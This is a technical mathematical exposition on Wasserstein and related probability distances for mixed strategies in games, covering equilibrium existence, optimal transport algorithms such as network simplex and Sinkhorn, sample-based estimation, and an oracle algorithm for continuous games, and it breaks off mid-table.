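All these bounds need continuous payoffs, which auctions lack. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose Ann values a painting at 10, Ben values it at 6, and Ann wins ties. Both bidding 6 is an equilibrium, because Ann earns 4 and would lose the painting by bidding less, while Ben could win only by paying more than 6. If Ann bids 5.99 instead, the profile is only 0.01 away from the equilibrium, but she earns nothing and could gain 4 by returning to 6. Any smaller reduction in her bid would also lose her the full 4, so no Lipschitz constant or modulus of continuity can bound her loss.

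The jump matters less if the opponent's bids are spread out. If Ben bids uniformly between 0 and 10, a bid of x by Ann wins with probability x/10 and earns her (10 − x)x/10 on average. Her average payoffs from bidding 5.99 and 6.01 then differ by only 0.004. Here the bound L·W_1 holds with L = 1 when Ann changes her strategy, but it would fail if Ben always bid 6.

A sequence of exact equilibria on finer and finer grids can also converge to a profile that is not an equilibrium. Suppose a coin toss decides ties and bids are in hundredths. Ann bidding 6 and Ben bidding 5.99 is an equilibrium, in which Ann earns 4. As the steps get finer, Ben's bid approaches 6, so in the limit both bid 6. The coin toss then leaves Ann with only 2 on average, and she could get almost 4 by bidding slightly more.

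Such a limit can still be a sound prediction. Dilmé proves that in standard auctions, Bertrand competition and wars of attrition, the limits of approximate equilibria do not depend on the choice of grids. Both players bidding 6 is such a limit, provided that Ann then wins and earns 4. The coin toss gives the wrong payoff at a single point, which players with finite grids can avoid.

*Approximation results for discontinuous games with an application to equilibrium refinement* (Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, 2012) identifies exactly when the limits are equilibria. Whenever strategies and their payoffs converge but the limiting profile is not an equilibrium, some player must be able to beat their limiting payoff by a fixed margin through deviations along the sequence. Ann's auction does not meet this condition. Her payoff along the sequence converges to 4, and she can get only slightly more than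 4 against a bid by Ben just below 6. Her profitable deviation exists only at the limit, where the coin toss reduces her payoff to 2.

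## Convergence of mixed strategies, and how other distances differ

Suppose a seller's nth strategy, δ_(1/n), is to always charge 1/n. These strategies converge in Wasserstein distance to δ_0, always charging 0, because δ_(1/n) is at distance 1/n from it. In total variation they never get any closer, because each gives the price 0 probability 0 and δ_0 gives it probability 1. The choice of distance therefore affects which sequences converge, and the usual proof that games have equilibria requires enough convergent sequences.

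### Weak convergence

Mixed strategies μ_1, μ_2, … converge weakly to μ if the average of every continuous function under μ_n converges to its average under μ. In any game with continuous payoffs, expected payoffs against μ_n then converge to those against μ.

Suppose a seller divides the price range from 0 to 10 into n equal pieces and picks one of their midpoints with equal probability. For n = 10, the prices are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. As n grows, these strategies converge weakly to the uniform strategy, because the average of any continuous function f over the midpoints approaches its average over the whole range. They also converge in W_1, because the optimal transport plan spreads the probability at each midpoint evenly over its own piece, moving it 2.5/n on average.

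On a compact metric space, weak convergence is equivalent to convergence in W_s for every s ≥ 1. Kroupa and Votroubek use this to prove that their algorithm approaches an equilibrium. Wang's bound for continuous payoffs shows that convergence in W_1 implies weak convergence. The bound goes to zero with W_1(μ_n, μ), so the average of every continuous function under μ_n converges to its average under μ.

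The other direction is harder because W_1 is the largest gap over infinitely many 1-Lipschitz functions, and weak convergence allows each function's average to converge at its own speed. But 1-Lipschitz functions cannot change quickly, so a finite list of them can approximate all the others. For prices, we can divide the interval into pieces of length h and list the functions that start at 0 and, on each piece, rise with slope 1, fall with slope 1 or stay flat. Up to an added constant, every 1-Lipschitz function is within h of one on the list. For h = 1 the list has 3^10 = 59,049 functions, and for smaller h it is far longer but still finite.

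On a general compact space, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem gives, for every ε > 0, a finite list of 1-Lipschitz functions such that every 1-Lipschitz function is within ε of a listed one, up to an additive constant. For large enough n, the integrals of each listed function under μ_n and μ differ by less than ε. The constant cancels when the two integrals are subtracted, so the integrals of any 1-Lipschitz function differ by less than 3ε. By duality, W_1(μ_n, μ) is then at most 3ε. For larger exponents, W_s ≤ D^((s−1)/s) · W_1^(1/s), so W_s also converges to zero.

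Weak convergence does not imply that the probability of every set converges. For example, δ_(1/n) converges weakly to δ_0, but the probability of the price 0 is 0 for every n and 1 in the limit. For a closed set like {0}, the probability can jump up in the limit but not down. The average of a discontinuous payoff may fail to converge for the same reason. Khan and colleagues recall that it does converge if the limit strategy gives probability zero to the set of points where the payoff jumps.

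### The space of mixed strategies is compact

If X is a compact metric space, then the space P(X) of mixed strategies on X is also compact under the Wasserstein distance, so every sequence of mixed strategies has a subsequence that converges to a mixed strategy.

The general result behind this is Prokhorov's theorem, which applies to collections of probability measures on a complete metric space with a countable dense subset. Every sequence in such a collection has a weakly convergent subsequence exactly when, for each ε > 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under every measure in the collection. If the action set is compact, it can serve as that set for every ε. If a player may name any positive number, the strategies δ_1, δ_2, δ_3, … violate the condition because their probability eventually moves outside any bounded set.

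On a compact set, the limit can be constructed fairly directly from a sequence of continuous functions f_1, f_2, … whose members approximate every continuous function uniformly. The averages of f_1 are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence of the strategies. That subsequence contains another along which the averages of f_2 also converge, and the same step can be repeated for each later function. Taking the nth strategy from the nth subsequence gives a single sequence along which the average of every continuous function converges. By the Riesz representation theorem, these limits are the averages under exactly one Borel probability measure, which is the limit strategy.

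### Total variation as a Wasserstein distance

The total variation distance between μ and ν is the largest gap between μ(E) and ν(E) over all sets of actions E. For strategies with finite support, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each action. A and B differ by ½ at each of the prices 4 and 5, and A and C differ by ½ at each of 4 and 9, so both distances are ½.

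Total variation is what W_1 becomes if any two different actions are at distance 1. The average distance under a coupling is then the probability that x and y differ. For any set E,

μ(E) − ν(E) ≤ P(x in E, y not in E) ≤ P(x ≠ y),

so no coupling can do better than the total variation distance. One coupling achieves it, by leaving in place all the probability that the two strategies share and moving only the rest. A and B share ½ at the price 9, so this plan moves the other ½ a distance of 1.

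Under this ground metric, a function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its values never differ by more than 1. Total variation is therefore the largest difference in expected payoff between the two strategies over all measurable payoff functions with values between 0 and 1, continuous or not.

With this gain in generality, the set of mixed strategies is no longer compact under the total variation distance. The strategies δ_1, δ_(1/2), δ_(1/3), … are all at total variation distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence of them converges.

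Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, bound W_1 from both sides when the supports are finite. Let d_min be the smallest distance between two different actions that either strategy plays, and d_max the largest. Then

d_min · TV(μ, ν) ≤ W_1(μ, ν) ≤ d_max · TV(μ, ν).

Under any coupling, the distance between x and y is between d_min and d_max whenever they differ, so the expected distance is between d_min · P(x ≠ y) and d_max · P(x ≠ y).

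A and C play only 4 and 9, so both bounds equal 5 · ½ = 2.5, and so does W_1(A, C). A and B together play 4, 5 and 9, so the bounds are 0.5 and 2.5. W_1(A, B) equals the lower bound because the only probability that moves goes from 4 to 5.

With infinitely many actions, the upper bound still holds with the diameter D in place of d_max, so convergence in total variation implies convergence in W_1. The lower bound becomes useless because different actions can be arbitrarily close. On a finite action set, the two kinds of convergence agree, but the distances can differ greatly. If prices come in hundredths, two strategies at total variation distance 1 can be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 apart in W_1.

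### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Prokhorov metric

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly observed play would reveal that a player uses μ rather than ν. For finite supports it is

KL(μ, ν) = Σ μ(x) log(μ(x)/ν(x)).

Suppose the seller plays C and an observer suspects A. Each price of 9 is twice as likely under C as under A, so KL(C, A) = log 2, or about 0.69, and ten such prices in a row are 1,024 times as likely under C. If the seller plays A and the observer suspects C, the first price of 4 rules out C, and KL(A, C) is infinite. The divergence is not a metric because KL(C, A) and KL(A, C) differ.

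The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μ‖ν) is infinite whenever μ gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under ν. This happens for A and B in either order, and for δ_(1/n) and δ_0 however large n is. When the divergence is small, the strategies are also close in total variation and in W_1. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so W_1 is at most D√(KL/2).

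The Prokhorov metric uses the ground metric. It is the infimum of all ε > 0 such that μ(E) ≤ ν(E^ε) + ε for every Borel set E, where E^ε is the set of actions less than ε away from E. Equivalently, it is the infimum of all ε > 0 for which some coupling of μ and ν puts the actions x and y more than ε apart with probability at most ε, so ε bounds both a distance and a probability.

The Prokhorov distance is ½ both from A to B and from A to C, because in each case a probability of ½ has to move at least 1. If prices are measured in units of ten, so that 4 and 5 are 0.1 apart, the distance from A to B falls to 0.1, while the distance from A to C stays at ½. The Prokhorov distance between two pure actions x and y is the smaller of d(x, y) and 1.

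| | A and B | A and C | δ_(1/n) and δ_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1/n |
| W_2 | 0.71 | 3.54 | 1/n |
| Prokhorov | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/n |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| KL, in the order named | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

If ρ is the Prokhorov distance, Gibbs and Su give the bounds

ρ² ≤ W_1 ≤ (D + 1)ρ.

The left inequality follows from Markov's inequality, which implies that under an optimal coupling x and y are more than √W_1 apart with probability at most √W_1. The right inequality holds because a coupling that keeps x and y within ε except with probability ε has an average distance of at most ε + Dε. So on a compact action set, the Prokhorov metric and W_1 have the same convergent sequences. Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets*, use the Prokhorov metric to replace mixed strategies with pure ones that depend on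 a private signal. Given a sufficiently random signal, a player can match any mixed strategy's expected payoffs to within ε using only finitely many actions.

### When total variation is the better choice

Some actions have no meaningful distance between them. If one player chooses a password and another guesses it, a guess with one wrong character earns no more than a guess with eight. Any two different passwords should then be the same distance apart, and if that distance is 1, W_1 equals total variation.

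The other main case is discontinuous payoffs, where total variation distance gives a bound. If a payoff takes values in an interval of length M, two strategies at total variation distance t have expected payoffs that differ by at most Mt. Gibbs and Su discuss this use of total variation for loss functions known only to be bounded.

In Bertrand competition, where the cheaper merchant sells all 20 tonnes, payoffs run from 0 to 200. Let the rival charge 8.995 and the seller 9, so that the rival earns 179.9. If the seller gives the grain away on 1% of days, the new strategy is at W_1 distance 0.09 and total variation distance 0.01 from the old one, and the rival loses about 1.80 on average. If the seller always charges 8.99, the W_1 distance is only 0.01, but the total variation distance is 1 and the rival loses everything. (Theories of small mistakes face the same choice, between rare deviations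 of any size and frequent tiny ones.)

### How compactness and continuity produce an equilibrium

Ville proved in 1938 that zero-sum games with continuous payoffs on intervals have equilibria. Glicksberg extended this in 1952 to games with any finite number of players, continuous payoffs and compact action sets. He finds an equilibrium as a fixed point of the map that sends each profile to its set of best replies.

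1. The set of strategy profiles is compact, because each player's P(X) is. It is also convex, since a mixture of two mixed strategies is a mixed strategy.
2. Expected payoffs are continuous. If every player's strategy converges, then so does the joint distribution of independent play, because its W_1 distance from the limit is the sum of the players' distances. The average of a continuous payoff therefore converges.
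3. Every player has a best reply to every profile, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum.
4. The set of best replies is convex. Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, so a mixture of two best replies earns the same as each of them.
5. Limits of best replies are best replies. If ν_n does at least as well as any action x against μ_n, for every n, then by continuity the limit ν does at least as well as x against the limit μ.
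6. A map with these properties, on a compact convex set, has a fixed point.

Adam and colleagues' zero-sum game shows why the best-reply map must have sets as values. Every mixture of 1 and −1 is a best reply to 0.2, but 0.2 is a best reply to only one of these mixtures.

For finite-dimensional sets, the last step is Kakutani's fixed point theorem. P(X) is infinite-dimensional if X is infinite, and Glicksberg extended the theorem to such spaces. He covers the compact set with finitely many small neighbourhoods and takes all mixtures of their centres, which form a finite-dimensional set. He then applies Kakutani's theorem to a slightly enlarged version of the map on this set. This gives an approximate fixed point, and as the neighbourhoods shrink, the approximate fixed points cluster at a true one.

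Finite grids of strategies give a second way to prove that the full game has an equilibrium. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the game restricted to each grid has one. As the grids get finer, some subsequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the full game, by the argument already used for ε-equilibria.

Both routes need a notion of convergence loose enough for P(X) to be compact and strict enough for expected payoffs to be continuous. Under total variation, every bounded payoff function has a continuous expected payoff, but P(X) is not compact. Under weak convergence, and so under W_1, P(X) is compact and every continuous payoff function has a continuous expected payoff.

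The fifth step also applies when the game itself changes. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Fundamental Solution Concepts* that if payoffs vary continuously with a parameter, limits of equilibria are equilibria of the limit game. But new equilibria can appear in the limit. In the one-player game with payoff −εx, always playing 0 is the only equilibrium for every ε > 0, but every strategy is an equilibrium when ε = 0.

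### Games without compactness or continuity

In a game that Wald published in 1945, two players each name a positive whole number, and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other. The action sets are not compact. Whatever Borel strategy the opponent uses, a player can win almost 1 on average by naming a large enough number. The payoffs add up to zero, so at any profile at least one player gets 0 or less and can gain almost 1 or more by switching strategies. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

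A single discontinuity can rule out an exact equilibrium. Khan and colleagues consider two shops on a street from 0 to 1, with customers spread evenly who go to the nearer shop. The first shop may locate anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and the second from 0.8 to 1. The second shop does best at 0.8. The first wants to be as close to 0.8 as possible without reaching it, since it gets 79.5% of the customers at 0.79 but only 50% at 0.8, where the two shops split them equally. The profile (0.79, 0.8) is a 0.005-equilibrium, but no exact equilibrium exists.

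Some games lack even approximate equilibria. In a 1957 game by Sion and Wolfe, two commanders each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and the second commander has an extra half unit fixed on the second battlefield. The larger force wins each field. The game has no ε-equilibrium for small ε, even though the action pairs form a compact square and the payoffs jump only at ties.

*Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) reviews the conditions that economists use in place of continuity. In compact games, two of them guarantee a mixed equilibrium if they hold when players may randomise. First, each player must be able to secure almost the current payoff even if the others deviate slightly, as a merchant in Bertrand competition can by cutting its price slightly. Second, whenever one player's payoff jumps down at a limit, another's must jump up. The shops satisfy the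 second condition but not the first. If both are at 0.8, the second shop has half of the customers, but no location available to it would keep more than about a fifth if the first shop moved slightly to the left.

### Equilibria in finitely additive strategies

Khan and colleagues keep the game as it is and enlarge the set of strategies. Their probabilities are defined for every set of actions and need to add up only over finitely many disjoint sets. A shop can then locate "just below 0.8" by giving probability 1 to every interval from 0.8 − ε up to but excluding 0.8. No Borel measure can do this, because the intervals shrink to the empty set as ε goes to zero. If the first shop plays this strategy and the second plays 0.8, they get 80% and 20% of the customers, and neither can gain by moving.

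In this model, a sequence of strategies converges only if the probability of every set converges, so the average of every bounded payoff also converges. The strategies δ_(1/n) therefore do not approach δ_0. Their cluster points are strategies "just above 0", which give the price 0 probability 0. Adding such strategies makes the space compact again.

The existence proof then resembles the one that uses grids. For each finite set of actions and each ε, it collects the ε-equilibria of all the finite games that include at least those actions, along with their limits. By Nash's theorem, any finitely many of these collections have a member in common. By compactness, all of them do, and that common member is an equilibrium. The proof works for any bounded payoffs, even with infinitely many players.

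The main drawback is that the players' strategies no longer determine their expected payoffs. Suppose both players in Wald's game use strategies that give probability zero to every finite set of numbers. Player 1 then exceeds any number player 2 names with probability 1, so averaging over player 1's number before player 2's gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1. Averaging in the other order gives −1. Fubini's theorem guarantees that the order does not matter for Borel strategies, but it does not hold for these. An equilibrium must therefore specify a joint distribution as well as the individual strategies, and every payoff from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff for player 1.

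Khan and colleagues select the equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite games, because the finite games then determine the joint distribution. Under this restriction, Wald's game has three possible payoffs, 1, 0 and −1, depending on who can name the larger number.

Even so, a zero-sum game can have more than one value. In the game of Sion and Wolfe, with payoffs shifted to run from −1 to 1, the first commander expects 0.4 if both choose from the same fine grid. If the second commander's grid comes closer to one half from below than the first's, the first expects only 1/3. Khan and colleagues conclude that the continuum leaves the game incompletely specified. This is a drawback for a reader who wants a theory to predict one value for each zero-sum game.

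The new strategies are also hard to handle, because their existence depends on a form of the axiom of choice and nobody can write one down explicitly. W_1 also doesn't separate them from ordinary strategies. "Just below 0.8" is at average distance 0 from 0.8, and every continuous function has the same average under both. The two are therefore interchangeable when payoffs are continuous, but the first shop gets 80% of the customers with "just below 0.8" and 50% with 0.8.

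## Calculating the distance and estimating it from observed play

Sellers A and B each play two prices, so one free number described all their couplings. With more actions, calculating the distance requires an algorithm. An analyst who sees only the players' actions, not their strategies, also has to allow for chance variation in those actions.

### A linear program

Suppose μ plays the actions x_1, …, x_n with probabilities μ_1, …, μ_n, and ν plays y_1, …, y_m with probabilities ν_1, …, ν_m. The variables are the nm numbers π_ij, where π_ij is the probability that moves from x_i to y_j. The task is to minimise

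Σ_i Σ_j d(x_i, y_j) π_ij

subject to these constraints:

- Σ_j π_ij = μ_i for every i
- Σ_i π_ij = ν_j for every j
- π_ij ≥ 0 for every i and j

This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are linear in the variables. One of the n + m equations is redundant, since the row totals and the column totals both add up to 1. For A and B, that leaves three equations in four variables, so one variable is free.

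Some optimal coupling has at most n + m − 1 positive entries. For any optimal coupling, one can draw a point for each of the n actions of μ and the m actions of ν, and a line wherever the coupling moves probability. If some lines form a closed loop, adding a little probability to every other line of the loop and taking the same amount from the rest leaves each action's total unchanged. The cost changes linearly, so either this shift or its reverse does not raise the cost. Continuing that shift until some line reaches zero breaks the loop. Repeating this removes every loop, and n + m points without loops have at most n + m − 1 lines between them. For two strategies on a grid of 1,001 prices in hundredths, the table has 1,002,001 cells, and some optimal coupling uses at most 2,001 of them.

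The network simplex algorithm searches among these loop-free plans. Peyré and Cuturi describe it using the charges f and g from the dual problem, where f(x) + g(y) must equal the distance d(x, y) on every cell the plan uses. If the sum is at most d(x, y) on all the other cells, the plan is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm adds a cell where the sum is greater than d(x, y).

For A and B, suppose the algorithm starts with the worst plan, which sends 4 to 9 and 9 to 5 at a cost of 4.5. This plan requires f(4) + g(9) = 5 and f(9) + g(5) = 4. Two equations do not determine four charges, so the algorithm adds the cell from 4 to 5, with no probability in it yet, and requires f(4) + g(5) = 1. Setting f(4) = 0 gives g(5) = 1, g(9) = 5 and f(9) = 3. But f(9) + g(9) is then 8, while the cost of leaving probability at 9 is 0. This excess is the 8 in the formula 4.5 − 8t. The algorithm therefore adds the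 cell from 9 to 9, which closes a loop. Moving ½ around the loop lowers the cost to 0.5, and the new charges for this plan pass every check.

### What exact solvers cost

For two supports of n actions each, the best proven bound on the running time of a version of the network simplex grows like n³, apart from logarithmic factors. Agazzotti, Chambolle and Royer (2026), in *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, note that other algorithms have better bounds but that the network simplex is the fastest in practice. *Inexact Bregman Sparse Newton Method for Efficient Optimal Transport* (2026) compares it with a newer solver. The network simplex was faster on several problems with supports of equal size, and the newer solver was faster on all three problems with 4,096 actions on one side and 1,024 on the other.

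In theory, the distance can be computed much faster than in n³ time. Optimal transport is a case of minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending goods through a network as cheaply as possible. Chen, Kyng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, solve it in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of links, which is n² here. No exact method can do much better on a general table, because reading the n² distances already takes that long. *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2026) contains the first practical implementation of that algorithm. *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (2026) presents a more classical algorithm that also takes about n² time. The best time for algorithms of that kind had been about n³ for nearly forty years.

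Few users need to write their own solver. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) points to the Python library POT, which includes a network simplex solver, and to OptimalTransport.jl for Julia.

### Actions on a line

When the actions are prices, there is a formula and no search is needed. Let F(p) be the probability that μ charges at most p, and G(p) the same for ν. These are the cumulative distribution functions of the two strategies. The formula is

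W_1(μ, ν) = ∫ |F(p) − G(p)| dp,

the area between the two graphs.

To derive it, take any coupling and draw a pair (x, y). The distance |x − y| is the total length of the prices p that separate x from y, meaning that one of them is at most p and the other is above it. The average distance is therefore

∫ [P(x ≤ p < y) + P(y ≤ p < x)] dp.

The difference between the same two probabilities is F(p) − G(p), because the cases in which both prices are at most p cancel. Since both probabilities are nonnegative, their sum is at least |F(p) − G(p)|, so no coupling has an average distance below the area between F and G.

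One coupling attains it by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then setting x to the lowest price with F(x) ≥ u and y to the lowest price with G(y) ≥ u. This matches equal quantiles, such as median with median. The price x is at most p exactly when u ≤ F(p), and y is at most p exactly when u ≤ G(p). So p separates the two prices only when u lies between F(p) and G(p), which happens with probability |F(p) − G(p)|.

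For A and B, F and G are both 0 below 4, ½ from 5 up to 9, and 1 from 9 on. Between 4 and 5, F is ½ and G is 0, so the area between them is ½ · 1 = 0.5, as before. Quantile matching pairs 4 with 5 when u is at most ½, and 9 with 9 otherwise.

Vallender published the area formula in 1974. De Angelis and Gray (2021) draw two consequences from it in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*. If every quantile of one strategy is at least as high as the same quantile of the other, W_1 is the difference between the average prices. This holds for A and B, whose averages are 6.5 and 7, so their W_1 is 0.5. If the two ranges of prices do not overlap, every coupling has the same average distance, so no optimisation is needed.

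Matching quantiles is optimal for every W_s, but the area formula holds only for s = 1. For larger s, one averages |x − y|^s over u and takes the s-th root. For two lists of n observed prices, one sorts both lists and pairs the prices in order, lowest with lowest. Sorting takes about n log n steps, so even a million prices can be handled quickly. In two or more dimensions the actions have no such order, so the distance has to be computed from the table again.

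### Entropic regularisation and Sinkhorn's method

Marco Cuturi's *Sinkhorn Distances* (2013) made large tables practical in machine learning by changing the problem slightly. Instead of the average distance alone, one minimises

Σ d(x_i, y_j) π_ij − τ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π_ij log π_ij.

H is the entropy of the coupling, which is larger when the probability is more spread out, and τ > 0 sets how much spreading is worth. Setting the derivative for each cell to zero, with charges f and g for the totals as before, shows that the solution has the form

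π_ij = a_i K_ij b_j, with K_ij = exp(−d(x_i, y_j)/τ).

Only the n + m positive numbers a_i and b_j remain unknown. Sinkhorn's method finds them as follows:

1. Compute the table K and set every b_j to 1.
2. Set a_i = μ_i / Σ_j K_ij b_j for every i, which makes every row total correct.
3. Set b_j = ν_j / Σ_i K_ij a_i for every j, which makes every column total correct and usually spoils the rows a little.
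4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row totals are close enough.

Sinkhorn and Knopp proved in 1967 that this rescaling converges. Its steps are multiplications and additions over a whole table, which graphics processors do very quickly.

For A and B with τ = 1, the row for price 4 in K is 0.368 and 0.007, and the row for 9 is 0.018 and 1. Step 2 turns the table into

| from A \ to B | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|
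| 4 | 0.491 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.491 |

The columns already add up to ½, so the method finishes after one step here. The plan's average distance is 0.572 instead of 0.5 because the entropy term makes some probability move farther than necessary. In general, the average distance is 0.5 + 4/(1 + e^(4/τ)), which is 0.977 for τ = 2 and 0.501 for τ = 0.5. As τ grows, it approaches 2.5, the average distance between two independent draws.

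The error is at most τ log n, where n is the size of the smaller support, because the regularised plan's average distance can exceed the best plan's by at most τ times its extra entropy, and the entropies differ by at most log n. The error also means that a strategy is no longer at distance zero from itself. For τ = 1, the regularised plan from A to A has an average distance of 0.033.

A small error therefore needs a small τ. *Fast Algorithms for Computational Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Barycenter* (Guo, Ho and Jordan, 2020) sets τ = δ/(4 log n) for an answer within δ of the true minimum. This leaves part of δ for the error from stopping early, and a final rounding step corrects the row and column totals. For 1,001 prices and δ = 0.01, τ is about 0.0004. K_ij is then so small for prices more than about 0.3 apart that a computer stores it as zero. Programs avoid this by working with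 logarithms.

### What Sinkhorn's method guarantees

If the largest distance is 1, Sinkhorn's method comes within δ of the true minimum in about n²/δ² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kun He (2026), in *Dimension-Free Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport*, traces how researchers lowered this bound from n²/δ³. Each further decimal digit of accuracy still multiplies the bound by 100, whereas the work of exact solvers grows at most logarithmically with accuracy. Guo and colleagues' method needs about n^2.5/δ operations, which is less than n²/δ² once δ is below 1/√n.

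For a fixed τ, Guillaume Wang (2026) proves in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis* that the error in the row and column totals after k steps is at most a constant divided by k, even if some moves are forbidden. With forbidden moves, no faster rate holds in general.

Kun He assumes that, for every action, more than half of the other strategy's probability lies within a distance c·τ of it, for a fixed c. The number of rounds then grows only with log n and log(1/error), and a simple rescaling of K at the start removes the log n. The constant in the bound grows like e^(14c), which is over a million for c = 1, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method scales well than for predicting its running time. It is also of little use when τ is small. If both strategies are uniform on the prices from 0 to 10, half of the probability is more than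 5 away from the price 0, so with τ = 0.0004 the constant c would have to exceed 12,000.

Xu and Ma (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, remove the regularisation error by multiplying K each round by the previous round's plan. After k rounds, this amounts to using a τ that is k times smaller. Their program handles 65,536 actions on each side, or over four billion cells, on one graphics processor. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and Ma has constructed a 72-by-12 table and a starting point from which it never does. The program stops when a set of valid charges shows that the plan is nearly optimal or when it reaches its round limit, so only an answer that passes the optimality check is trustworthy.

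### Samples from two strategies

An analyst rarely knows μ and ν. If she observes n independent draws from each, she can give each draw probability 1/n and calculate the distance between the two empirical strategies.

The distance between the samples is usually positive even when both players use the same strategy. If two sellers both play A for 25 days, one will typically charge 4 on more days than the other, and the distance between the samples is 5 times the difference in the share of such days. This distance averages 0.56, which is more than the true distance of 0.5 between A and B. With 100 days each, it averages 0.28.

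This follows from duality. W_1 is the largest gap in average payoff over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Sampling error raises the gap for some functions and lowers it for others, and the maximum is reached at a function whose gap was raised. For the same reason, the distance between samples from two different strategies is on average at least the true distance.

When actions lie on a line, as prices do, the sampling noise in the estimated distance shrinks like 1/√n. If two samples of n prices are drawn from the same strategy, with distribution function F, their empirical distribution functions at any price p differ by a random amount with standard deviation √(2F(p)(1 − F(p))/n), which is at most 1/√(2n). Integrating this bound over prices from 0 to 10 shows that the two samples are on average at most 7.1/√n apart. For the uniform strategy, the average is about 4.4/√n.

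In higher dimensions a different obstacle takes over. Suppose a seller sets prices for five kinds of grain, each uniformly between 0 and 10, and the distance between two price lists is the largest difference in any one price. However well n lists are placed, they leave gaps. In d dimensions, the average distance from a random list to the nearest of them is at least

5 · d/(d + 1) · n^(−1/d),

because cubes around the n lists must fill the whole space before no gaps remain. This is a lower bound on the distance between the sample and the strategy, and two samples are on average at least as far apart. In one dimension the gaps contribute only 2.5/n, and the 1/√n from chance dominates. From three dimensions on, the gaps dominate.

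*The Speed of Mean Glivenko–Cantelli Convergence* (Dudley, 1969) proves a convergence rate of n^(−1/d) for dimensions d ≥ 3. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2015) covers all dimensions and exponents, including the rate n^(−1/2) on a line. In the borderline case of two dimensions, Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády showed in 1984 that the rate is √(log n / n) for uniform draws from a square.

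For two samples from the uniform strategy, these formulas give the number of observations per seller at which the noise averages a given size:

| average noise | one price | five prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | at least 1,300 |
| 0.1 | about 2,000 | at least 126 million |

Halving the noise takes 4 times as many observations with one price and 32 times as many with five.

Some strategies in five dimensions are easier to estimate. If the seller chooses among a few fixed price lists, the rate is 1/√n in any dimension. The estimate of the expected payoff in one known game also converges at 1/√n, because it is the average of a single function. The slow rate comes from requiring a guarantee for all 1-Lipschitz payoffs at once.

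### Testing whether two players use the same strategy

Since the distance between samples is positive either way, the analyst needs to know how large it would be by chance. A permutation test finds out from the data:

1. Calculate W_1 between the two samples.
2. Put all the observations in one pool, split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate W_1 between the groups.
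3. Repeat step 2 a few thousand times.
4. The p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + N), where N is the number of random splits and k is the number with a distance at least as large as the original one.

If both players use the same strategy and all the draws are independent, every split of the pool is equally likely to be the real one. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the strategy is and however many dimensions the actions have.

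How well the test detects a real difference depends on the distance. Suppose one seller charged 4 on ten days and 9 on ten days, while the other charged 9 on all twenty. The distance is 2.5, and only about 0.04% of all splits have a distance that large, so the test clearly separates A from C. If the second seller instead charged 5 on ten days and 9 on ten days, as B would, the distance is 0.5. About 62% of all splits have a distance at least that large, because a split that puts one extra 9 in one group already has a distance of at least 0.4. The test doesn't detect the difference, although the first seller never charged 5 and the second never charged 4. With total variation in place of W_1, the p-value for this second comparison is about 0.005.

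W_1 gives little weight to the difference between 4 and 5, which is a drawback when testing whether the strategies differ at all. Total variation gives full weight to even the smallest difference, so it fails when prices come from a continuum. No price then occurs twice, so every split has a total variation distance of 1 and the p-value is always 1.

The test also requires independent draws. If a seller keeps each price for a week, twenty days contain only about three separate decisions, and shuffling single days makes ordinary differences look significant. In that case, the analyst should shuffle whole weeks.

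## Algorithms that approach an equilibrium in Wasserstein distance

A fixed grid of actions can yield an approximate equilibrium, but the grid must be fine everywhere, even where nobody would play. For a seller who sets five prices, a grid with 101 values for each price has more than ten billion points. Oracle algorithms start with a few actions and add more where needed, while particle methods keep the number of actions fixed and move them. Both keep changing the actions in use, so they need a distance that can compare strategies with different supports.

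### The multiple oracle algorithm

The multiple oracle algorithm of Kroupa and Votroubek applies to every continuous game. It starts with a finite set of actions for each player and a tolerance ε, and then repeats four steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the subgame, in which players may use only the actions in their current sets.
2. For each player, find a best response to the other players' strategies among all the actions of the full game.
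3. Stop if no player gains more than ε by switching to this best response.
4. Otherwise, add the best responses to the players' sets and return to step 1.

An "oracle" is any procedure that carries out step 2. We can follow the algorithm by hand in the zero-sum game with payoff 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. Ann chooses x and receives this amount from Ben, who chooses y, and both choose from −1 to 1. In equilibrium Ann plays 0.2, and Ben plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 otherwise. If both start with only the action 0, the first five rounds are:

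| round | Ann's strategy | Ben's strategy | Ann could gain | Ben could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 (56%), 0.75 (44%) | 0 (50%), 1 (50%) | 0.28 | 1.33 |
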